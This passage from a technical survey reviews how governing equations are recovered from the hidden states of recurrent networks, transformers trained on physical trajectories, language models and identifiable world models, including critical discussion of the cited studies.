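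### Equations for how people learn from rewards

Psychologists have a different use for recurrent networks. They train a network to predict a person's choices, then read an equation out of it as a theory of how the person learns. A common test is the two-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. In the standard model, the person keeps a value Q for each option and updates the chosen one after seeing the reward r:

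Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(r − Q(t)) = (1 − α)Q(t) + αr,

where α is the learning rate. The chance of choosing the first option depends on β(Q₁ − Q₂), where β measures how consistently the person picks the better one.

In SINDy's terms, this is a discrete law with two terms, Q and r. Other theories add terms. If people learn at a rate α₊ from a reward of 1 and α₋ from a reward of 0, the law becomes

Q(t+1) = (1 − α₋)Q + α₊r + (α₋ − α₊)Qr,

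so a product term appears exactly when the two rates differ. If people forget options they haven't tried lately, the unchosen option gets an equation of its own. The library needs some care, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the columns for r and r² are identical.

The network is needed because Q is not observed. *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior* restricts the network's memory state to a few dimensions, so that its variables can serve as the option values, and applies SINDy to these variables. Human choices are noisy, so the method trains an ensemble of networks to get stable results. It recovered various known learning rules from simulated players of the bandit game.

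*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces the method's successor, SPICE, which also builds in assumptions from psychological theory so that it needs less data and computing time. SPICE can give different people different equations, whereas older models usually gave everyone the same equation with different constants. In simulations, it accurately recovered both the terms and the parameters of known models. On human bandit data, its equations predicted choices better than existing models did. Among participants with depression, some terms were different or missing, including a nonlinear one that governs exploration and makes behaviour more flexible.

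Recovering parameters is more meaningful here than in most of the earlier examples, because the choice rule restricts the coordinates. Suppose the network stores cQ + d for both options instead of Q. The choices stay the same if β is divided by c, and the law becomes

Q′(t+1) = (1 − α)Q′(t) + αcr + αd.

The reward coefficient changes and a constant appears, but the coefficient of Q′ is still 1 − α, so we can read the learning rate from it. If the model fixes how values become choices, replacing Q with a nonlinear function of Q would generally change the choice probabilities and fit the data worse. Language models and general-purpose recurrent networks have no comparable constraint on their hidden states.

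The simulations show that the procedure works when the true model is a short equation of the kind it looks for. They don't show that human learning follows such an equation, and predicting choices better than older models doesn't show this either. The finding about depression needs particular care because sparse regression drops terms that the data don't clearly support. A group whose choices are noisier could therefore lose a term from its equation even if it has the mechanism that the term describes.

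Equation discovery can also be done without a neural network. In *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette and colleagues used it to develop a model in which people update their estimate of the chance of a reward nonlinearly. They also tested SINDy on simulated agents, in groups of 100 with identical parameters, and it recovered all three learning rules they tried, including one with different learning rates for good and bad outcomes.

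Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks small enough to interpret directly instead of replacing them with equations. They found that networks with just one to four units often predict animal and human choices better than classical cognitive models. A one-unit network can be described without an equation. In a bandit task with two options and rewards of 0 or 1, each trial has four possible combinations of choice and reward, so four curves plotting the next state against the present one describe the whole network. These curves are exact, whereas a SINDy equation is an approximation that may leave out a small but real effect. But an equation is easier to compare with existing theories, and curves become impractical beyond two or three units.

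### Surplus dimensions create false dynamics

Another reason to keep such networks small is that extra hidden dimensions can develop dynamics that the modeled system doesn't have. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, and a network learns it along with a third variable that obeys dw/dt = −3w and has no effect on the output. The network's predictions are still perfect. SINDy would find three equations that correctly describe the network, but the third would correspond to nothing in the true system. For researchers studying the network itself, the third equation is a real but unimportant finding, but for those using the network as a model of a brain or a person, it is a false discovery.

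Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, measured how often this happens. They simulated chaotic systems, including Lorenz, and used each to drive the firing of artificial neurons, ten in the first experiments. They then trained two kinds of model to reconstruct the firing from noisy spikes, one using a GRU (a standard recurrent network) and the other a neural ODE.

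The main measure was how much of the variation in the model's hidden state an affine transformation of the true state could explain. A probe instead predicts the true state from the hidden state, so it could score perfectly even if the hidden state also contained a great deal of unrelated motion.

On the three-variable Arneodo system, the GRU needed ten dimensions to reconstruct the firing as well as a neural ODE did with three. The GRU's highest score on the main measure was 0.69, with 50 dimensions, so by this measure at least 31% of the variation in its hidden state was unrelated to the true system. The three-dimensional neural ODE scored 0.94. Neural ODEs with many more dimensions than the system also scored worse, though the decline was gradual.

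The surplus also appeared at the fixed points. Large GRUs had many extra attracting directions there, like the variable w in the example, and large neural ODEs tended to add decaying oscillations that the true system didn't have. Someone who applied Sussillo and Barak's analysis to these models could easily have mistaken real features of the models for features of the brain.

Versteeg and colleagues traced the neural ODE's advantage to two design choices, and removing either one made the model much worse. The neural ODE adds a change to the present state instead of computing the next state afresh. It also computes that change with a separate network, so it can represent a complicated law in few dimensions. A GRU can become more capable only by adding units, each of which adds a dimension. This makes the success of the tiny networks in Ji-An and colleagues' study more surprising, but a person's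 choices in a simple game are probably much easier to model than a chaotic attractor. Versteeg and colleagues similarly note that the targets of networks trained on tasks are usually simpler than recorded brain activity.

Choosing the number of dimensions by accuracy doesn't reliably avoid the problem. For two of the systems, the neural ODE's fit improved little beyond three dimensions, the correct number. For the Lorenz system, models with five and ten dimensions fitted the spikes substantially better than one with three. Versteeg and colleagues suspect that in a strongly chaotic system, extra dimensions help the model correct small errors in its starting state.

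All the models also did poorly near the Lorenz fixed point between the two lobes, where few trajectories pass. The six-term law that Bakarji and colleagues learned from a single Lorenz variable was inaccurate in the same place. Researchers recording from brains and people can rarely start the state near such a point.

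## Transformers trained on physical trajectories, and language models (from 2024)

A transformer's hidden vector at one position need not be a complete state, unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, because attention also reads from earlier positions. This makes it harder to fit a single equation to the hidden vectors, so researchers studying transformers trained on physics have mostly started from a known law or method of calculation and tested whether the network contains it.

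### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, used a weight on a spring, whose position x obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0.

Here ω sets the frequency and γ the damping. They concentrated on the undamped case, γ = 0, which also describes small swings of a pendulum. With v for the velocity, the law becomes a linear one for the state s = (x, v):

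ds/dt = As,  where A has the rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ).

Each training series listed 65 positions and velocities at a regular interval Δt, and the network had to predict the next pair from the earlier ones. Because ω and Δt differed from series to series, it had to infer their effect from the data. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods it might use:

| Method | How it calculates the next state | Quantity the network would need |
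|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of several earlier states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | The present state plus corrections from the first few powers of AΔt | Powers such as (AΔt)³ |
| Matrix exponential | The present state multiplied by one matrix | e^(AΔt) |

For an undamped spring, the matrix exponential gives

next x = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v
next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v.

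These formulas are exact for any interval, whereas the other two methods are accurate only for short ones. Suppose ω = 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. After an interval of 1, its true position is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.50. After an interval of 3, the true position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included intervals as long as a full oscillation, so a network that relied on such an approximation would often have made large errors.

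### Testing for the method

Kantamneni and colleagues first used a simpler task to work out what would count as evidence. A network receives pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with w unknown, and has to predict y₂ for a new x₂. It could calculate w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or it could calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, without ever calculating w.

They chose four tests for such an intermediate quantity. A probe should be able to read it from the hidden states, and networks that predict better should store it more accurately. It should also account for most of the variation in some hidden state, since a useless byproduct is unlikely to do so. Finally, changing the stored value should change the output in a predictable way.

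For the last and hardest test, the researchers trained 25 networks of different sizes on the simple task and tried to make each behave as if w were 0.5. This worked in four networks, partly worked in five and failed in 16. Some of the five partial successes had stored the square of w, and their outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5.

They then trained 25 networks on the undamped spring:

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
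|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between storage and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the intervention in the last row, they replaced a hidden state with one calculated only from the intermediate quantity. They also recalculated the quantity for a different Δt and checked whether the network predicted as if its data had that interval. The matrix exponential again worked best.

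The other two methods may score fairly well only because their quantities are related to e^(AΔt). When Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt) alone, probes for the other methods scored about as well as they had on the real networks.

This is good evidence that many of the networks used the entries of e^(AΔt), although doing better than a guess is a low standard and seven of the 25 networks didn't meet it. It is weaker evidence that they multiplied the present state by that matrix. The two-point formula from the pendulum example, which predicts the next value from the last two, is also exact here for both position and velocity. The only matrix entry it needs is cos(ωΔt), so a network that used it could also pass the intervention test. The high probe score for the whole matrix suggests that the best networks stored the sines as well, but not that they used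 them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might operate alongside the matrix exponential.

The evidence was much weaker with damping. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. The intervals were shorter in these experiments, so approximate methods would have worked better, and the network may have used one that wasn't tested. Probing for known methods can't identify such a method, but symbolic regression on the hidden states might at least suggest a candidate. Kantamneni and colleagues left the damped case to future work.

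One clue was that networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they come to rest could also predict heavily damped springs, which return without oscillating. The textbook solutions for the two cases look quite different, but the differential equation is the same, so the networks probably hadn't learned the textbook solution for the oscillating case.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits was much larger, with 109 million parameters. Its training data contained 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems. Each token stood for one of 7,000 bins along a coordinate axis. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

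For the further training on forces, they first supplied 1% of the true force vectors for our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 systems with one planet each, and ran PySR on its predictions for others. The inputs to PySR were the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r. The permitted operations were addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sine, cosine and the exponential function, which are enough to write Newton's m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas:

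| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

As a control, they replaced the network with a simple "oracle" that had access to the true state of each system. It predicted a force by looking up the two most similar states in the training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search itself could find it.

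Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is hard to accept because all five samples came from the same test set, so the differences between the formulas probably come from the sampling and the search. The formulas also make little sense as laws. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance and can only vary between 0.54 and 1, although the simulated planets' masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The formula for sample 4 can be negative, which is impossible for the size of a force. A simpler explanation is that no short formula relates the network's predictions to the masses and distance, and PySR returned whatever fitted slightly better than a constant.

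The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it had access to the masses. As with the small moons in Lemos and colleagues' study, a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, so even a network that calculated accelerations perfectly couldn't work out the force from such an orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, but the network then had to memorize what those values implied for a thousand systems.

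Two other results suggest that the missing masses don't explain the whole failure. Predictions for our solar system were still poor when the forces were scaled so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. And when a transformer was trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose combined motion should reveal both masses, PySR still returned an incorrect law, m₁/e^r.

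All these formulas describe the network's outputs after the extra training, not its hidden states. Even recovering Newton's law would have shown only that the network could easily learn to output the right forces, not that it used them to predict orbits. The network might instead predict a planet's path from the size and shape of its orbit, and a formula limited to masses and distance couldn't express that method.

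Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model the positions from five solar systems with ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for them than for the transformer's predictions, but Vafa and colleagues caution that this may be because they used fewer systems.

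### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reasons behind the failure, starting with how the original network received its data. The network represented each of the 7,000 bins by its own vector of 768 numbers, which were random before training. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

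It learned this only roughly. In the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bin vectors with an R² of about 0.86. The probe turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds, one per quadrant. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone gravity, though they accept that the map could be stored nonlinearly. The network predicted positions much more precisely than one would expect from this map, so it must have had better spatial information in some form.

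They also studied the effect of the bins with small transformers trained on sine waves. For V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed at large D, so the formula probably predicts a better map than a network like the original would learn.

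The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to small errors that built up during rollouts until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network better at recovering from its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every training set size they tried.

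The last change was to the number of earlier positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only a position and a velocity, and two successive positions supply both, at least approximately. Liu and colleagues compared networks that used two positions with networks that used 100. They probed for the force, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, including its long and short axes. The best probes had these approximate R² values:

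| Quantity | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The scores changed gradually between the two lengths. The longer record also made predictions far ahead more accurate, so training for accuracy alone would favour the network that stores the force less precisely.

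The two networks differ, but less than their names suggest, since an R² of 0.9 means that most of the information is present. These probe results meet the first of the four tests that Kantamneni and colleagues proposed, but Liu and colleagues don't report overwriting the force to see whether the predicted orbit changes.

There is a simple reason for a network with two positions to calculate the force. When the interval Δt is short,

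next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration,

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. In Liu and colleagues' units, with Δt = 0.2, this formula is off by only about 0.0001 for a circular orbit of radius 1. But their data also included orbits that pass within 0.1 of the sun. From the closest point of the tightest such orbit, the formula puts the planet about 3.5 away from the sun at the next step, although that orbit never takes it beyond 0.9. A network that predicts these orbits well must do something more than add this one term, so finding the force in its hidden states doesn't give us the whole rule it follows.

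### What the two orbit studies settle

Changing how the coordinates were represented wasn't enough to make the network encode the force precisely. Given 100 earlier positions, Liu and colleagues' network predicted orbits well but still encoded the ellipse more precisely than the force.

Their network with two positions also shows that the failure isn't a general limit of transformers. The researchers did rely on some knowledge of physics, since they chose the restriction knowing that Newton's law depends only on the present state. Lemos and colleagues built much more into their graph network, including Newton's second and third laws.

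We still don't know whether the network with two positions uses the force to make its predictions, or whether PySR could recover the inverse-square law from it. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the extra training on forces or run a symbolic regression. Their simulations also kept the sun's mass fixed and left out the planet's, so no analysis of this network could recover the role of the masses in Newton's law. They describe automatically extracting symbolic laws from such networks as a challenge for future work.

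### Layers as time in language models

In a language model, a law across layers would describe how the model computes a single prediction. Describing how the model's internal representation of the text changes with each new token would require a separate law.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before the attention step and before the feed-forward step in each layer, which gave 64 points per trajectory. Neighbouring points were highly correlated, and the steps between them grew towards the end, especially in the last third of the model. When an autoencoder compressed each vector to two numbers, the paths were curved but straightened in the later layers.

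Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each of the 4,096 numbers in the stream against its own rate of change across layers. The curves turned about 11 times on average, which they compare to unstable periodic orbits. But anything that goes up and down tends to circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. Even a sequence of unrelated random numbers tends to circle in one direction. The average was near zero when they shuffled the order of the layers, but that would be expected if they shuffled the values together with rates they had already calculated. The turns therefore don't show that the activations follow a law of oscillation.

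In a more informative experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the hidden state to different points in the plane of the first two principal components and let the remaining layers run. The trajectory tended to return towards its usual path after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far away after a move at the first or last layer. This suggests that the middle layers correct some disturbances, but each move also erased everything in the hidden state outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that the model might respond differently to subtler changes. They did not fit an equation to the trajectories.

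*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) proposes five measures of these paths, based on properties such as length, curvature and convergence. The measures make it easier to compare models, but they don't predict where a new hidden state would go. A change of coordinates can also alter both length and curvature. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that the movement from layer to layer doesn't determine the computation behind it. Even a good law for that movement could therefore fail to explain how the model reached its answer.

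### Beliefs that change with each token

The closest thing to an equation for how a language model's hidden state changes from token to token comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated these sequences with hidden Markov models, which produce symbols while moving at random between states that an observer can't see.

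One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer knows this rule but starts reading at an unknown point. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the next symbol is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. After the observer reads a 0, these beliefs change to

(a, b, c) → (c/2, a, 0) / (a + c/2),

and after a 1 they change to

(a, b, c) → (c/2, 0, b) / (b + c/2).

An observer who starts with equal beliefs and reads 01 knows the random bit comes next. One who reads 10 thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1, but they assign different probabilities to the symbols after that. These formulas are a governing equation in discrete time, with the beliefs as the state and the symbols as the external input. For any hidden Markov model, the observer multiplies the beliefs by a matrix that depends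 on the latest symbol, then rescales them to add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol stores these beliefs. For a process called Mess3, with three states and three symbols, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the three beliefs reproduced this fractal, even on the 80% of the data that they had left out of the fit. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal is so specific that a coincidental match seems very unlikely.

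A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The regression found these beliefs only when it used all the layers together. Distances between the stored beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only poorly matched differences in the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later symbols.

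This is compatible with another result from Vafa and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Vafa's team trained a transformer on the board game Othello and then gave it new tasks based on the positions. The transformer tended to treat two different boards more alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 means always telling boards apart, it scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. But a network can store a distinction that it doesn't use when it learns a new task. Othello is also far more complicated than Shai and colleagues' processes, which had three to five states.

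Shai and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by the rule. Fitting an equation wouldn't settle this. If the regression gives the correct beliefs at every position, those beliefs obey the update rule however the network calculated them. A suitable SINDy library could therefore recover the rule even if the network calculated each belief separately from all the earlier symbols. A transformer can't apply the rule once per symbol to a sequence much longer than its number of layers, because each layer adds only one step to a chain of dependent calculations.

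The equation also depends on the choice of hidden Markov model, since infinitely many models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues argue that a transformer should represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one. They knew the hidden Markov model in their experiments, so they could calculate the correct beliefs for the regression. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. They also expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could store them only in compressed form.

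### The search for an equation in a large language model

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a short governing equation recovered from the hidden states of a large language model. Limited keyword searches of preprints for SINDy and symbolic regression applied to such models found none, but they could have missed some work.

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) comes closest, with a model of how hidden states change as a language model reasons. It assumes that the model switches between several regimes, each with its own linear law and its own noise. In regime i, the average change in the hidden state h is

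V(MᵢVᵀh + bᵢ),

where V selects a small number of directions, Mᵢ is a matrix and bᵢ a constant vector. A table of probabilities controls the switches between regimes. The case for using several regimes is that neither of two standard noise distributions fitted the changes that a single linear law left unexplained. This is a law of motion, but it isn't short in the sense that SINDy aims for. With 20 directions, for example, each regime would need 420 coefficients for the average change alone. The matrices also depend on the choice of axes within the selected directions, so their individual entries have no fixed meaning.

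Researchers have had more success describing parts of language models with code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses programs to reproduce the attention patterns of individual attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens the model uses. Replacing 30–40% of a model's heads with their best-matching programs left its question-answering ability intact. However, a substantial share of heads had no good match, and replacing too many heads made the model's answers worse. Like SymTorch's formulas, which describe single blocks of a network, these programs describe individual components and don't give a law for how the whole hidden state changes.

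## World models built to have recoverable coordinates (from 2025)

Designers can build a world model to restrict which coordinates it can learn, instead of interpreting whatever coordinates training produces. Hidden trajectories alone don't determine the coordinates, but assumptions about the noise, the distribution of the states or their effect on the observations can help determine them. Some proofs show that, under such assumptions, the learned coordinates must be an affine transformation of the true state, or even the true variables in an unknown order. Most of these models, like SJEPA, predict later latent coordinates without reconstructing the observations. The guarantees require data that meet the assumptions, and some of the assumptions exclude most systems whose governing equations researchers would want to discover.

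### Noise as a ruler

Random disturbances usually make equations harder to recover, but they can help to fix the coordinates. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, studied systems that receive a random push at every step:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + ε(t),  y(t) = g(x(t)).

Here x is the true state, f the law, ε the noise and y the recorded data. The function g can be strongly nonlinear as long as different states give different recordings. An encoder h turns each recording into latent coordinates, and a network f̂ predicts the next latent coordinates from the current ones. Training is contrastive, so the model learns to pick the recording that actually came next from among thousands drawn at random. A candidate scores higher the closer its latent coordinates are to the prediction, measured by squared distance.

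González Laiz and colleagues prove that the latent coordinates are an affine transformation of the true state, and that f̂ is the true law rewritten in those coordinates. The proof assumes that f is invertible and that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every state and present in every direction. It also assumes that the data are unlimited and that training finds the best possible model.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable. Let r(x) = h(g(x)) be the latent coordinate that the encoder gives to the state x. The model does best when its score for a candidate matches the log-probability that the candidate comes next, after a correction for how common the candidate is overall. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this log-probability is also a negative squared distance. For every present state x and candidate state w, therefore,

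(f̂(r(x)) − r(w))² = (f(x) − w)²/σ² + c(x),

where c(x) doesn't depend on w. Differentiating with respect to w and then x gives

f̂′(r(x)) r′(x) r′(w) = f′(x)/σ².

Only the left-hand side contains w, so r′(w) is the same for every w and r is a straight line. Differentiating the first equation twice with respect to w shows that the slope is 1/σ or −1/σ. The latent coordinate therefore measures the state in units of the noise. With several variables, an unknown rotation or reflection replaces the unknown sign.

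The noise spreads the possible next states by the same amount everywhere, and the model's squared distance fits only if this spread is also constant in the latent coordinates. Storing the cube of a variable s would violate this condition, because a spread of 0.1 in s would become about 0.3 near s = 1 and 1.2 near s = 2.

Without noise, the next state is exactly f(x), and the condition becomes f̂(r(x)) = r(f(x)), which any invertible r can satisfy. If the noise affects only some directions, it sets no scale in the others, and the encoder can stretch them unevenly. Mechanical systems are often close to this case, because a random force changes the velocity directly but the position only through the velocity.

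The result also depends on where the noise enters. If a researcher adds Gaussian noise to a recurrent network's hidden vector, the theorem guarantees recovery of that vector only up to an affine transformation, and the researcher already has the vector. To recover a pendulum's angle, the noise in the angle has to be the same in every state. The theorem doesn't cover noise that varies with the state, such as the noise in Hinz and colleagues' example of a particle between two wells. With such noise, training would probably favour a coordinate in which the noise looks uniform, whether or not that is the physical position.

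González Laiz and colleagues tested the method on million-step simulations, using a random four-layer network to convert each simulated state into 50 measurements. For a rotating linear system, an affine map from the latent coordinates explained 99% of the variance in the true state. Ordinary contrastive learning, which has no f̂ and treats successive states as similar, reached 74%. For the Lorenz system, where f̂ switched between up to 200 linear laws, the figures were 94% and 41%.

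In the Lorenz experiment, the method found the coordinates but did not learn a useful law. The learned law also scored 94%, but González Laiz and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions were little better than assuming no change.

### Gaussian variables in LeJEPA

LeJEPA is a training recipe with two parts. It pulls together the latent coordinates of related observations, such as consecutive video frames, and it keeps the overall distribution of the coordinates close to a round Gaussian cloud, so that they can't all collapse to one point. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse when this recovers the true variables. They assume that the variables are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes according to

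z(t+1) = ρz(t) + √(1 − ρ²) η(t),

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. They prove that the training loss is then lowest exactly when the latent coordinates are a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

The proof splits any function of Gaussian variables into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one step to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, which are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. The loss pulls successive coordinates together, which favours high correlation, so any nonlinear part increases the loss. This excludes the nonlinearly twisted Gaussian cloud, which methods based on statistical independence alone cannot rule out.

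The guarantee weakens gradually if training is imperfect. For one variable with ρ = 0.9, if the loss is 5% above the minimum, the latent coordinate differs from the true variable by at most about 6% of its variance. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, only those with Gaussian variables have this linear guarantee.

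However, these assumptions leave equation discovery with almost nothing to find. Apart from the noise, every variable decays towards zero at the same rate, and none affects another. This excludes the Lorenz system and the pendulum, whose angle changes according to its velocity. The argument would also fail if the rates differed. If one variable had a correlation of 0.99 and another 0.9, the square of the first would have a correlation of 0.98, so a nonlinear function could have a higher correlation than a true variable.

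### Footprints in DSReg

A rotation still mixes the variables, and because the Gaussian cloud is round, no statistic of the latent coordinates can reveal the right axes. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the set of observed quantities that each latent variable affects, called its footprint. Suppose an object's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and its colour affects pixels 2 and 3, giving four dependencies. If a rotation mixes position and colour, each mixture generally affects all three pixels, giving six. DSReg therefore chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

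Two assumptions make this work. No two variables may have the same footprint, although footprints can overlap or lie inside one another. The effects of different variables on an observation also mustn't cancel exactly when the variables are mixed. The second condition is stricter than it sounds. Take

x₁ = z₁ + z₂,  x₂ = z₂,

which has three dependencies. With u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, this becomes

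x₁ = √2 u₁,  x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2,

which also has three, so counting can't choose between them.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, when both assumptions hold, DSReg recovers each true variable up to its sign and position in the list. It would then be meaningful to ask which terms appear in a governing equation and which variables interact. DSReg can also work on a trained network without changing it, but only if the network's coordinates are a linear transformation of the true ones. Zheng and colleagues take that premise from the LeJEPA theorem, so all of the theorem's restrictions apply here too.

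Moving systems such as the pendulum pose another difficulty because the encoder needs at least two frames to determine the state. Over a short interval Δt, the earlier angle is about θ − ωΔt. Every pixel of the earlier frame depends on θ and ω almost entirely through this combination, which is very nearly the cancellation that the second assumption rules out. The description of the two frames with the fewest dependencies therefore uses two angles rather than an angle and a velocity.

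### Energy in CIPHER and known features in Edwin

Another option is to require that the law conserve or lose energy. In port-Hamiltonian form, a law is

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H,

where H is the energy and ∇H the list of its partial derivatives. The matrix J redistributes energy without changing the total, and R removes it. For a damped pendulum, H = ½ω² − (g/L) cos θ, J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the only nonzero entry of R is a friction coefficient c in the lower right corner. Multiplying out gives dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω.

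*Identify then Realize* (Li, Moyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in a two-stage method called CIPHER. The first stage trains an encoder contrastively on windows of recent observations, together with a neural ODE that predicts the latent coordinates. The second freezes the encoder, then learns an invertible change of coordinates and a port-Hamiltonian law. If each window determines the state and the encoder keeps this information, the latent coordinates match the true state up to a smooth invertible map.

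This is a much weaker guarantee than an affine one, and the energy form doesn't strengthen it. If J and R can vary with the state, a port-Hamiltonian law remains port-Hamiltonian in any smooth coordinates. Constant matrices are more restrictive but still allow the nonlinear canonical transformations of classical mechanics. In an experiment on three bodies moving under gravity in three dimensions, Li, Moyer and colleagues stopped the second stage from changing the coordinates. The R² for 50-step predictions fell by only 0.003 with state-dependent matrices but by 0.13 with constant ones, which fits this account.

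The energy form also contributed little to prediction there. The first stage alone scored 0.736. Adding a second stage raised the score to 0.852 with an ordinary neural ODE and to 0.871 with the energy form, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 between runs. All these scores were calculated after fitting a nonlinear map to the true states. CIPHER's energy is a learned function, not a formula, and symbolic regression on it would give a formula in coordinates that could be any smooth distortion of the physical ones.

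Edwin, the method in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, ties the latent coordinates to something the researcher already knows. It is for non-negative data, such as concentrations measured at many places, and approximates the share of the total at place i and time t by

exp(−Σₖ Zₖ(t)Yₖ(i)) / Ω(t),

where Ω(t) makes the shares add up to 1. The variables Z change over time and follow a sparse law. The variables Y differ from place to place, and a second sparse equation expresses them in known features, such as position.

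For the spreading bell curve, Edwin's second equation would be Y = x², so Z is the coefficient of x² in the curve's exponent, or one over twice the variance. Z follows the law dZ/dt = −4DZ², where D is the diffusion constant.

If the approximation is exact and uses no more variables than it needs, the Zs and Ys are determined up to a linear mixing, because any mixing of the Zs requires an opposite mixing of the Ys. Favouring sparsity in the known features can then fix the axes. For a bell curve that moves as it spreads, the Ys can be x² and x, which takes two terms, whereas x² + x and x² − x take four. Edwin also sets the number of terms automatically by minimising the error times the number of terms, so it adds a third term only if that reduces the error by more than a third. In tests, different random starts led to the same latent structure and the same form of equation. Edwin can't use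 most hidden states directly because they include negative values, but it could use quantities such as firing rates or output probabilities.

### world2vec and its measures

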